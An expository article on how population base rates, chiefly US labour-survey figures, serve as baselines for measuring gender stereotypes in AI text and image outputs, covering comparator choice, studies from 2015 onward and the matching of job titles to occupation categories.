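# Population base rates as baselines for measuring gender stereotypes in model outputs

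## What a base rate is and how it became a test for stereotypes

Language models and image generators often have to choose a person's gender when the user hasn't specified it. Asked for a story about a nurse or a picture of an engineer, the model supplies a pronoun, a first name or a face. To test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes, researchers commonly collect many such outputs and compare them with official statistics on who does the job. These statistics are base rates. A base rate is the share of a stated population that belongs to a group, such as the percentage of working nurses who are women.

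Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a nurse, and 99 of the nurses are women. The base rate is the share of real nurses who are women, which is around 87% for registered nurses in the United States, according to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, which draws on the government's 2025 labour survey. The share of women in the stories is 12 percentage points above that base rate, 49 points above an even split, and 52 points above the share in the US workforce as a whole, which is 47%.

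The choice of baseline can also change whether a model appears to overrepresent or underrepresent women. If another model makes the nurse a woman in 70 out of 100 stories, its share of women is 17 points too low compared with the nursing workforce, but 20 points too high compared with an even split. One critic could accuse the model of underrepresenting women in nursing, and another of stereotyping nurses as women, without either making an arithmetic error.

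### The terms

The output share is the percentage of a model's outputs, for one job and one prompt, in which the person is a woman. In the nurse stories, it is 99%. A comparator is any set of shares that someone compares the outputs with. The most common is the workforce share, the base rate among people now employed in an occupation. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 3.1% of carpenters and 89.6% of receptionists and information clerks in 2025. The gap is the output share minus the comparator. A target is a comparator that outputs ought to match for some stated use. Researchers disagree about which comparator, if any, should be a target.

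The meaning of "stereotype" is less settled. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015), which later audits took as their model, defines a stereotype as a belief that individuals in a group generally have certain traits or behaviours. By that definition, a stereotype can be accurate, and an accurate one may help a person who has no better information. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotypes as generalised and unjustified beliefs about a social group. The belief that nurses are generally women fits the 2015 definition, but whether it fits the 2025 one depends on what counts as justification, and the 87% figure is at least partial support. Base rates help assess whether such a belief is accurate.

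### Difference, exaggeration and harm

Someone who calls a model "biased about nurses" may mean that its outputs differ from reality, that they exaggerate reality, or that they do harm. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

To show a difference, a researcher needs only an output share, a base rate and enough outputs to rule out luck.

Exaggeration means that, across many jobs, a model makes male-majority jobs more male than they are and female-majority jobs more female. If the nurse is a woman in 99 of 100 stories, the model may be exaggerating, but the result would fit equally well with a model that shows too many women in every job, which is called a shift. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that a base model, one not yet fine-tuned, assumed more women than the labour figures show in nearly all of 84 occupations,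 including some in which most workers are men. Image generators can show too few women instead. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), hair stylists are 92% women in the labour data but 31% in the pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion, and teachers are 74% women in the data but 17% in the pictures from another. These errors are large, but for these two jobs they run against the stereotype.

Subtracting a base rate from a model's output rate cannot show whether the output harms people. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) defines bias as a systematic deviation from a norm, in this case that a model should associate an occupation equally strongly with either gender. A model that reproduced the 87% base rate exactly would therefore still count as biased. Whether that bias is harmful, however, depends on the application. A translation system that turns every doctor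 into a man and every nurse into a woman spreads a false picture of the world, while the same association in another product might never reach a reader.

Outputs can also match the base rate and still be objectionable. A model could write stories in which 87% of the nurses are women, but offer the nurse stories to girls and the pilot stories to boys. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, tests for this kind of problem without using labour statistics. Its principle is that when nobody has stated a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the capabilities, activities or roles in the stories offered.

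### Why a model has an output share

A percentage such as 87% women comes from many stories, because a single story has only one nurse. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse picked up", and the model gives "her" a probability of 90% and "his" 10%, ignoring all other words. If one story contains "her", a reader cannot tell whether its probability was 90% or 55%. A researcher can tell by sending the same prompt many times and counting the results. Image generators also vary, because each picture starts from fresh random noise.

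This is why studies in this literature use large samples. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked three language models for 10,000 personas (short invented profiles of people) for each of 41 US occupations, and a fourth model for 1,000 each. It made every request in a separate context so that earlier personas could not affect later ones, for example by making a male nurse more likely after nine female nurses.

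The output share also depends on how the software selects each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which removes the randomness, as Sivakumar and colleagues note. A model that gave "her" a probability of only 55% would then write "her" in all 100 stories. The example of the 99 nurses is invented, but lopsided results also occur under default settings. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, with those settings, gender came out mostly as modal output, meaning that the model gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, even though the real workforce is mixed.

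### Image search, 2015

The comparison predates today's large language models. In July 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations and had three crowd workers label the gender of the people in every image. They then dropped the job titles whose images didn't clearly show the gender of people doing the job, which left 45 occupations. "Hairdresser" returned hairdressers with their clients, "baker" returned people with the surname Baker, and "dishwasher" returned mostly machines. They used Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates as their "gold standard" for the actual gender split in each occupation.

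The search results were fairly close to the labour figures, with two distortions. First, women were somewhat underrepresented overall. For an occupation that is half women, the fitted curve predicts about 45% women in the pictures (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). Second, the results appeared to exaggerate each occupation's gender imbalance, though the evidence for this is weaker. A curve that included exaggeration fitted the data better than one that didn't, but only at p = 0.06. Both distortions reduce the share of women pictured in male-majority jobs, but they roughly cancel in female-majority jobs, where the pictures were about right. A small gap in one group of jobs therefore doesn't show that the results are free of distortion.

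The same paper also reports an experiment on viewers that bears on harm. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, then returned two weeks later, viewed a page of results with a manipulated gender mix, and estimated again. Their first estimates were already good, and the manipulated page changed them only a little. In the fitted model, estimates are about seven percentage points higher after a page showing only women than after one showing only men. Participants answered immediately after viewing the page, so the experiment shows a short-term effect but doesn't establish whether years of exposure would produce a larger one.

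Kay and colleagues set out three possible standards for how a search engine should show men and women in pictures of a job. It could exaggerate the stereotype or accept the existing exaggeration, which users might prefer, because they rated results more highly when the pictures fitted the stereotype of the job. It could match the real share of men and women in each job, which would take only a small correction and might make people's estimates more accurate over time. Or it could show men and women equally, which would probably lower the perceived quality of the results at first but might eventually weaken the association between job and gender. Their "gold standard" covered the facts about each occupation, and they left open which of the three standards the pictures ought to follow.

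Pew Research Center (2018) repeated the exercise with 105 occupations and more than 10,000 images. In most of the occupations, women's share of the images was somewhat lower than their share of workers in the 2017 labour figures.

### Word embeddings, 2017

Base rates entered research on language models by another route. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, typically around 300, which a program learns from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses end up close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a preprint that *Science* published in 2017, asked whether the position of an occupation word reveals who does the job. For each occupation word *w* they computed its average closeness to eight female words (she, woman, daughter and so on), subtracted its average closeness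 to eight male words, and divided by the spread of all sixteen values:

$$s(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in \text{female}} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in \text{male}} \cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x \in \text{all}} \cos(w,x)}$$

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which increases as their directions become more similar. Across 50 occupations, the score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the 2015 US labour data. The embedding was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, without a separate table of employment figures.

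Caliskan and colleagues called this kind of association "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and distinguished it from the prejudices about race and gender that they found in the same embedding. The correlation of 0.90 shows that the embedding's associations track the workforce, but not how far they depart from it for any job. A correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, whatever the line's slope, so an embedding that exaggerated every occupation's gender imbalance could correlate just as well as one that understated it. The association score is also not a percentage, so it can't be compared directly with workforce percentages.

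The correlation also varies between studies. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) made a similar comparison with British official statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared workforce shares with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is, and found that the embedding matched the ratings more closely than the workforce shares.

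### Sorting jobs: WinoBias, 2018

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used the same labour figures differently. Coreference resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test, WinoBias, uses sentences like "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had stayed late." The context implies that "she" is the nurse. If "she" is changed to "he", the answer is still the nurse, but the pronoun now goes against the stereotype. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both versions.

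All three systems tested failed, scoring on average 21.1 points lower on sentences that went against stereotype, as measured by F1, a 100-point accuracy measure. On the harder sentences, which offer no grammatical clue, the best system of the day scored 74.9 when the sentence matched the stereotype and 47.7 when it went against it. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), a separate paper with nearly the same title, introduced a related test, Winogender, whose 60 occupations come from the list of Caliskan and colleagues.

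WinoBias uses base rates only to sort occupations into female and male stereotypes. Its forty occupations range from carpenter (2% women) to secretary (95%), and the cutoff is 50%, so editors, at 52%, count as a female stereotype just as nurses do at 90%. The standard for passing is equal accuracy, and matching the percentages doesn't improve a system's result. Some later work sorts more cautiously. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), on student writing with AI help, labels a job stereotypically female or male only if at least 60% of its workers are of that gender, and calls the rest neutral. Under that rule, six of the forty WinoBias jobs, including manager and editor, would be neutral.

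Sivakumar and colleagues gave WinoBias to large language models, which are newer than the systems it was built for, and still found higher accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype. With a plain question, though, the larger Llama 3 model came close to passing, with 99.0% accuracy on those sentences and 97.0% on sentences that went against the stereotype. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls WinoBias foundational but criticizes it for covering only two genders and a fixed list of 40 jobs.

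### Stories, personas and images

Researchers now compare generated stories, personas and images with base rates, but some check only whether the gender skew runs in the same direction. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) took eleven occupations that the image generator Midjourney rendered as female and checked which way each one leans in the labour data. Eight had a published figure, and seven of those were majority female. The exception was newscasters, at 41.1% women. This check cannot distinguish a generator that matches the workforce's proportions from one that always shows women in occupations where they are only a modest majority.

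van der Linden and colleagues ask for more. They expand the three standards of 2015 into five patterns that a set of outputs can show: it can match the labour figures, exaggerate the lean of each job, reduce it, or show too many or too few of some group throughout. They treat the figures as "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal", since a model that matches them can make existing inequalities look natural. For gender, all four of their language models produced the S-shaped curve that Kay and colleagues had seen in image search, with male-majority jobs pulled towards all men and female-majority jobs towards all women.

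## Choosing what the outputs should be compared with

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked each of six language models 30 times to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States, without specifying the character's gender. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many, and by how much, depends on what the share is compared with. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for the models with the lowest and highest shares of women.

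| Comparator | Share of women | Gap at 77% | Gap at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | +44.0 | +67.0 |
| US residents | 49.8% | +27.2 | +50.2 |
| Equal categories | 50.0% | +27.0 | +50.0 |

The models differ from all three comparators in the same direction, but the size of the gap varies. Comparing them with residents instead of the workforce shrinks the gap by 16.8 points, and comparing them with an equal split between categories shrinks it by only another 0.2. For gender, then, the practical choice is between the workforce share and roughly half.

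### The candidates

The gender split of a workforce is a suitable baseline for tasks meant to reproduce that workforce. If a hospital simulates 1,000 nurses to estimate the cost of a new parental-leave policy, the share of women must match that of its actual nursing staff, or the estimate will be wrong. Zheng and colleagues mention workforce simulation and historical reconstruction as examples of such tasks.

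For tests of hiring, the people who are qualified for a job or who apply for it are a better comparator than the people who do it, since the groups may differ. If a company invents CVs to check a screening program, they should resemble the applications it receives, and its present staff are a poor guide to those if past recruiters turned women away. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a software company that wants a better gender balance and hires the same proportion of its female applicants as of its male ones. The gender balance of its new hires would then match that of its applicants, whatever the balance in its existing workforce. There is no obvious figure for the share of women among people qualified to be chief executives, since no licence or degree defines who is qualified.

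For stories and pictures that are set in a present-day place and have no more specific purpose, the place's resident population is a suitable comparison. OpenAI adopted a version of this comparison for its image generator in 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change for prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter", meant to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately.

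Equal shares of women and men make sense for a stock-image library, where customers look through a page of pictures and pick one. Women are 3.1% of US carpenters, so a page of 20 carpenter pictures drawn at that rate would contain no women about half the time, and a customer who wanted a picture of a woman would have to search again. With equal shares, customers could find a picture of either a woman or a man on the same page.

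A researcher can also measure the variety of a model's outputs without setting a target share. If a model makes all 30 chief executives women, its output is repetitive whatever the right share may be, and a measure of variety will detect that. But variety is highest when every category has an equal share, so a researcher who treats more variety as always better has made equal shares the target without defending that choice.

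An advertiser might want characters who resemble the people who will see the advert. Outputs can also be compared with popular beliefs about a job or with the text a model learned from, though neither is a base rate for the job.

### Four decisions behind a target

Zheng and colleagues accept any of these comparators as a description, but they object when researchers make one of them a target without saying why. They set out four decisions, which they call commitments, that a researcher must make and defend before choosing a target.

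The researcher first states what the outputs are for and what counts as one output. In the chief executive case, one output is one main character. Because the characters are invented, no single one can have the wrong gender, so the researcher assesses the mix of genders across many characters. Zheng and colleagues state a general use, in which the model portrays a present-day society. They rule out historical reconstruction, writing for a particular audience, and simulating a workforce, because the prompts ask for none of these.

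The next decision is whether the representation of residents or of workers counts. Zheng and colleagues argue that "a chief executive in the United States" names a society, and that it matters whether a model includes or leaves out members of that society when it fills the role. They call this a premise and accept that a critic could reject it. They do not give the same standing to the people who now hold the job. Those people got there through schooling, training, hiring, promotion and, in some cases, discrimination. The figure of 33.0% combines all these influences and doesn't show which of them a story should reproduce. A researcher who wants workforce shares as a target must therefore defend copying the workforce as a goal, because the accuracy of the labour figures doesn't establish that stories should match them.

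Knowing whose representation counts doesn't yet produce a percentage, so the researcher also needs a rule for dividing the characters up. Zheng and colleagues give every resident equal weight, which means that each group's target is its share of the population:

$$P^*(a \mid G, R) = P^*(a \mid G) \approx \frac{\text{residents of } G \text{ in category } a}{\text{all residents of } G}$$

Here *a* is a category such as "woman", *G* is the place and *R* is the role. The role appears only in the first term, so the target is the same for chief executives, nurses and cleaners. The alternative is to give every category equal weight, which means 50% each with two genders. If the researcher adds a category for non-binary people, each share becomes a third, although the population hasn't changed.

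Last, researchers have to find figures for the baseline. For the US, Zheng and colleagues take the 49.8% from United Nations population estimates. These estimates include children, who are generally too young to run companies, and they record sex, whereas a story conveys gender through pronouns and words such as "mother". Workforce figures also depend on who is counted. The 33.0% covers all US chief executives, but women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, according to Hellström and colleagues. Compared with that 5%, a model that writes 77% of chief executives as women has a gap of +72 percentage points.

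Even after all four decisions are made, a gap doesn't by itself show unfairness. Zheng and colleagues say that conclusion needs two more premises: that the unfairness of a mix of characters is measured by its distance from the best-justified target, and that the target used is close enough to that one. Collecting more outputs makes the measured share more precise, but it can't establish either premise.

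### What happens when the comparator changes

Zheng and colleagues applied their scheme in a benchmark called AP-Bench. Six models wrote both short stories and character descriptions about six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) in 12 places. Half of the prompts did not mention the character's demographics, and the other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without saying what they should be. Each model produced 30 outputs for each combination, or 8,640 per model and 51,840 in all.

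The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of shares, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no category in common. When Zheng and colleagues compared the outputs with residents, the six models' headline scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. A model that matched its targets would score no more than about 0.033 by chance. They then compared the same outputs with equal shares for every category. The scores for individual combinations of attribute, place, role and format changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. Some rose and others fell, so the headline scores changed much less. GPT-5.6's headline score, for example, fell from 0.561 to 0.493.

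None of these large effects concerns gender. The headline score averages race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and it leaves gender out because the population sources record sex instead. Zheng and colleagues report gender separately. When prompts did not mention demographics, the gender scores against residents ran from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. A model that made every character a woman would score about 0.31 against an even split, as would one that made every character a man, because the measure ignores direction. GPT-5.6 was therefore close to the maximum. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the direction. When the prompt did not specify gender for nurses, engineers and chief executives in four of the places, women were 57% of the characters from Qwen3.7-Max and 99% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, with the other four models in between.

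Replacing residents with equal categories makes little difference to the gender scores, since women are between 48% and 51% of residents in all 12 places. Replacing residents with the workforce is more informative for gender. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the US stories and found that all six models were further from the workforce than from residents. The models' average scores across the six roles ranged from 0.153 to 0.276 against residents and from 0.214 to 0.325 against the workforce.

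Those averages don't show that changing the baseline can move the scores for individual jobs in opposite directions. Suppose a model makes every nurse and every chief executive a woman. Compared with residents, both jobs score about 0.31. Compared with the workforce, nurses score only 0.07, because most real nurses are women, while chief executives score 0.46. The model can therefore look better or worse depending on which job is reported.

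### The same target for every job

If the formula's target is the same for every job, a model should portray half of all nurses and receptionists as men and half of all carpenters as women. A model that chose each nurse's gender by coin toss would meet this target on average, while one that matched the nursing workforce, at 87% women, would miss it by 37 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues accept that their target would make half the nurses in a model's stories male. They argue that a story can portray nursing accurately without reproducing the gender mix of nurses. They also describe the target as a zero point for measurement, and say an evaluator may decide that some departures from it are desirable. This makes half-male nursing easier to accept, but it weakens their claim that "a target governs what a model's outputs ought to look like". If outputs may depart from the target whenever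 an evaluator sees good reason, it is little more than a comparator.

There is a deeper problem with going from counting all residents to using 50% as the baseline. Residents were counted because a model shouldn't treat any of them as incompatible with a role. But a set of stories in which 13% of the nurses are men presents men as uncommon in nursing, which they are, rather than incompatible with it. The objection to exclusion rules out a model that never writes a male nurse, but it gives no basis for choosing between 13% and 50%.

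The rest of the argument depends on the rule that gives every resident equal weight. Zheng and colleagues defend it as a presumption, which holds until someone offers a good reason to weight people differently. A critic could object that the prompt includes a job as well as a place, and that nurses obviously have a closer connection to a story about a nurse than other residents do. Zheng and colleagues reply that the role determines what the character does but leaves open who the character is. That may be right, but the place could equally determine only where the story happens, and they admit that the wording of the prompt doesn't settle the matter. Their argument shows that using workforce shares as the baseline needs a defence, but not that using residents needs less of one.

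### The case for workforce shares

The obvious defence of using population base rates as the baseline is accuracy. People form impressions of the world partly from stories and pictures, and a model that makes half of all carpenters women misrepresents who does the job. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) points out that computer scientists often call any difference between men and women in a model's associations a bias, whereas psychologists would call the same difference accurate if it matched reality.

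In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini image generator was producing black Vikings and Asian Nazis that no one had asked for, and Google suspended the service. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, uses the term "overkill fairness" for this loss of factual or historical accuracy in the pursuit of fairness.

The Gemini case is weaker support for using workforce shares as a baseline than it seems. A picture of Nazi soldiers can be historically inaccurate, but a nurse in a story set today has no true gender for the model to get wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, with a test prompted by the Gemini affair. They expect the model to be accurate on factual questions, such as which gender has the higher employment rate, but to favour no group when it has to choose among four individuals, for example to say who is least likely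 to have shoplifted.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and even-handedness conflict. Take questions with two possible answers, and let *a* be the proportion that a model gets right. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an even split), the evenness of its answers can be at most

$$-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

A model that is right half the time can score up to 1, one that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47, and one that is always right scores 0. The proof applies to questions with one right answer, and a request for 100 nurses doesn't have one. A group of 87 women and 13 men is accurate as a set and also mixed.

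So the accuracy argument has to be about sets of outputs, and it matters who sees the whole set. Someone who reads one story about a male nurse hasn't learned anything false. But the case for using workforce shares as the baseline is strong for a website that publishes 1,000 such stories, or a textbook with a picture on every page.

A second reply is that accuracy can't always be the goal, because some base rates would be bad targets. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, include the prompt "a person suspected of a crime" in their study of image generators. They decline to use US arrest records as a target for skin tone because, they say, the records reflect factors such as policing patterns. But arrest records are a doubtful measure of who commits crimes, while labour surveys try to count the people who do a job, so the example doesn't apply well to labour figures. The remaining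 worry about those figures, which Zheng and colleagues raise, is that an accurate count may still be partly the product of discrimination.

### The case for equal shares

The best argument for equal shares is that workforce figures may reflect past exclusion. If employers and schools kept women out of a job for decades, a model that matches the workforce repeats the resulting imbalance in its outputs, most strongly in the jobs where women are rarest. An even split keeps past hiring from shaping new outputs, and it lets any reader find someone like themselves in the role. It also needs no labour statistics, which go out of date and vary by country.

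The argument for an even split works better for chief executives than for nurses. Lowering the share of women among nurses from 87% to 50% would remove many women from stories about a profession in which they are the large majority. One can reply that men have faced barriers to nursing too, and that an even split would help to remove those barriers. But then the argument depends on each job's history, which won't justify the same number for every job.

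Wanting to correct past exclusion doesn't lead to 50% in particular either. Zheng and colleagues say that a corrective target has to specify which groups it adjusts, in which direction, by how much, and how the remaining groups share what is left. Someone could defend 77% women chief executives as compensation for a century of stories about male bosses, and someone else could defend 40%. Google reportedly raised the proportion of women in its image results for "CEO" when few large companies had a woman in charge. Hellström and colleagues cite this as a choice of "the world as it should be" over "the world as it is", but that choice doesn't determine what the proportion should be.

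The outputs can't reveal a corrective purpose either. Zheng and colleagues imagine a group that makes up 10% of the population and has a corrective target of 30%. A model that produces the group 30% of the time might be following that target, applying a crude preference for diversity everywhere, or overproducing the group by accident. The same doubt applies to the women chief executives in the six models' outputs.

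Equal shares are also open to the objection that they present an invented world. Stories in which half of today's chief executives are women could lead readers to think that the barriers have gone. Both this objection and the case for equal shares depend on how much readers infer from what they see, and there is little evidence about that. In the 2015 image-search experiment, viewers' estimates differed by only about seven percentage points between all-women and all-men pages. A page that matches the workforce and an evenly split page would normally differ less, so there is less reason to fear misleading people or to hope to change their minds.

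The right target depends on how the model will be used, so a researcher who knows the use can choose accordingly. Someone auditing a general-purpose model usually doesn't know the use, and does better to report how far the outputs are from both the workforce share and an even split, without calling either gap the error.

### Training a model towards a target

For developers the choice has direct consequences, because they can train a model towards whichever target they pick. Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as distance from a desired distribution, which may be an even split or the real-world shares. They took 225 occupations from the 2024 US labour figures and put them into sentences such as "My sister works as a carpenter", using 11 pairs of male and female words. From a model's scores for the two versions they calculated a share for each gender, and then the distance from the target:

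$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}p(g)\ln\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

Here *p* is the desired share of each gender and *q* is the model's. The result is 0 when they match.

Shrestha and Srinivasan first worked with three older models from the BERT family, which predict missing words in a sentence. Training towards an even split removed more than 98% of the distance to that target, while training towards the labour figures removed only about 60% to 67%. Matching the labour figures is much harder because the real share differs from job to job, whereas an even split is always the same, and they tested the models on occupations that were absent from the training set.

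Before training, Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that generates text, was at a distance of 0.0008 from an even split and 0.118 from the labour figures. Its measured bias was therefore almost zero against an even split but considerable against the labour figures. Training towards the labour figures cut the distance from them to 0.051, with little loss of general language ability.

The contrast comes partly from the choice of occupations. In four-fifths of them, at least 70% of workers are of one gender, so a model with an even split in every job was bound to score badly against the labour figures. For dental assistants, who are 92% women, such a model has a distance of 0.21. The near-zero score comes from comparing whole sentences, so it doesn't show that Llama would write equal numbers of men and women. If the score is an average over all the words, the words that both versions share will make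 the two results more similar. When Zheng and colleagues had a later model, Llama 4 Maverick, invent nurses, engineers and chief executives, 98% of them were women.

Shrestha and Srinivasan recommend comparing outputs with real-world shares where facts matter most, for example in health care, where some conditions differ by sex. They also warn that these shares often reflect systemic inequality, and say that developers should justify using them case by case.

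Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target. In their system, a person who wants pictures of doctors can ask for a uniform mix, a mix based on statistics that a language model looks up, or proportions of their own. The system then divides the pictures among more specific prompts in those proportions. They measured the results for skin tone, not gender. With a uniform target, the distance from an even mix of light, medium and dark skin fell by about 77% on average in their main image generator. They also tested an extreme setting that gives most or all of the pictures to a single group, solely to see how far the control would go. They acknowledge that a user could choose such a setting to exclude people.

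## Finding workforce figures and matching them to job titles

Most of the workforce shares quoted so far come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households that the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures are quick to look up, but deciding which one matches a word like "cleaner" takes longer, and the choice can change the gap by 60 points.

### The survey and its occupation table

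The survey covers civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Each month's sample is about 50,000 households, according to *Georgia*, a page of state unemployment data that summarises the national definitions. People count as employed if they did any work for pay or profit in the survey week, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business or on a family farm. One adult usually answers for the whole household, so a person's recorded job may be based on someone else's description.

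A household in the Current Population Survey takes part for four months in a row, drops out for eight, and returns for another four. The first interview is generally a personal visit, at which the interviewer records the demographic characteristics of everyone in the household, and most later interviews are by telephone. These details come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, which also explains why the October 2025 data are missing. The government was shut down from October 1 to November 12, so nobody collected the October figures, then or afterwards. The 2025 annual averages therefore cover 11 months, and the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

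The missing month probably has little effect on occupation shares. If the share of women in some job was six percentage points higher in October than in the rest of the year, leaving October out would lower the annual average by half a point. Falling participation is a more lasting concern. Only 64.0% of households responded in November 2025, the lowest rate on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. The survey's weights correct for some differences between households that respond and those that don't, but the mix of jobs in the two groups may still differ after weighting.

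The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the annual averages as a set of tables, beginning with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Bias researchers use Table 11, which covers detailed occupations. Each row gives the number of people employed in an occupation, in thousands, and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. The 2025 table, the newest, lists 3.528 million registered nurses, 87.3% of them women. The table shows dashes instead of percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers.

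The percentages are survey estimates, and they can look more exact than they are in occupations that are small or mostly one gender. The 2025 table lists brickmasons as 0.0% women and skincare specialists as 100.0%. Some women certainly lay bricks in the United States, but the survey reached too few of them to affect the published figure. If a model made one bricklayer in 100 a woman, its gap would be +1 point, but that would not be good evidence that it overrepresents women.

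### How the survey classifies jobs

Interviewers ask people what kind of work they do and what their main duties are, and coders at the Census Bureau use the answers to assign an occupation category. Coders classify a person with two jobs by the main one.

The job categories derive from the Standard Occupational Classification, which US statistical agencies share. Its codes are nested, and those beginning with 37 cover building and grounds cleaning and maintenance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists janitors, maids, pest control workers and their supervisors in this group. Janitors are 37-2011, and maids and housekeeping cleaners are 37-2012. The classification defines occupations by their duties. For janitors, the Bureau says these include heavy cleaning, such as washing walls and removing rubbish, and may include tending a boiler.

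Those wage pages come from a separate survey of employers. It uses the same codes and is good for checking what a category means, but it doesn't record workers' sex, so the shares have to come from the household survey.

When a job title is vague, a higher level of the classification usually covers too many occupations to be a good match. The whole cleaning and maintenance group was 41.3% women in 2025, but about a fifth of its members were landscaping and groundskeeping workers, whom the title "cleaner" does not describe. Only 7.9% of those workers were women.

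### From a prompt to a category

A prompt contains an everyday word, and the table contains official categories. A researcher can get from one to the other in five steps.

1. List the job titles exactly as they appear in the prompts.
2. For each title, find every category that an ordinary reader might mean by it, including any in distant parts of the table.
3. Choose a main match and write down the reason, the code, the year of the table and the candidates that lost.
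4. If a title covers several categories equally well, average their shares in proportion to the number of people employed in each.
5. Calculate the gaps again with the alternatives, and report which results change.

It is best to finish the first three steps before looking at any outputs. Someone who already knows that 20% of the cleaners in a model's outputs are women can, perhaps without meaning to, pick an occupational category that makes the gap from the workforce figures look very large or disappear.

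For many titles the choice hardly matters. The table below gives the 2025 shares of women for some common prompt words.

| Prompt word | Obvious match | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Registered nurses, 87.3% | Licensed practical and vocational nurses, 89.9%; nurse practitioners, 90.5% |
| Doctor | Physicians outside emergency medicine, radiology and surgery, 41.7% | Surgeons, 25.9% |
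| Teacher | Elementary and middle school teachers, 79.2% | Preschool and kindergarten, 97.1%; secondary, 56.5%; postsecondary, 52.3% |
| Hair stylist | Hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists, 92.0% | Barbers, 17.7% |

Pooling all three kinds of nurse gives 87.9% women, within a point of the figure for registered nurses alone. "Teacher" is harder to match because the prompt doesn't specify the kind of school. If 75% of the teachers in a model's outputs are women, that share is four points below the figure for elementary and middle school teachers and 18 points above the figure for secondary school teachers.

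Later studies often inherit these decisions along with a list of titles. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), which tested 22 open models that answer questions about pictures, took its 40 occupations from WinoBias, a 2018 pronoun test. WinoBias lists "cleaner" as a female stereotype, at 89% women, and "janitor" as a male one. Other researchers have matched "cleaner" quite differently.

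### Cleaner

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, an audit of image generators, matched "cleaner" to two categories: "janitors and building cleaners" (about 29% women) and "maids and housekeeping cleaners" (about 89% women). It used their weighted average, 46%, but warned readers to treat that number with caution.

An employment-weighted average is the share of women among all the workers in the chosen categories put together:

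$$f=\frac{\sum_i n_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people employed in category *i* and $f_i$ is the share of them who are women. In the 2025 table, janitors number 2,341 thousand and are 36.2% women, while maids and housekeeping cleaners number 1,392 thousand and are 86.4% women. The average is

$$\frac{2341\times 36.2+1392\times 86.4}{2341+1392}\approx 54.9\%$$

A plain average of the two percentages is 61.3%, which is too high because it gives the smaller category the same weight as the larger one.

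Suppose one model makes 20% of its cleaners women and a second makes 50% of them women. The table shows the two models' gaps from each possible baseline side by side, in percentage points.

| Comparator | Women | Gap at 20% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors, audit's figure | 29% | −9 | +21 |
| Both categories, audit's figure | 46% | −26 | +4 |
| Maids and housekeepers, audit's figure | 89% | −69 | −39 |
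| Janitors, 2025 | 36.2% | −16.2 | +13.8 |
| Both categories, 2025 | 54.9% | −34.9 | −4.9 |
| Maids and housekeepers, 2025 | 86.4% | −66.4 | −36.4 |
| Cleaners of vehicles and equipment, 2025 | 20.7% | −0.7 | +29.3 |

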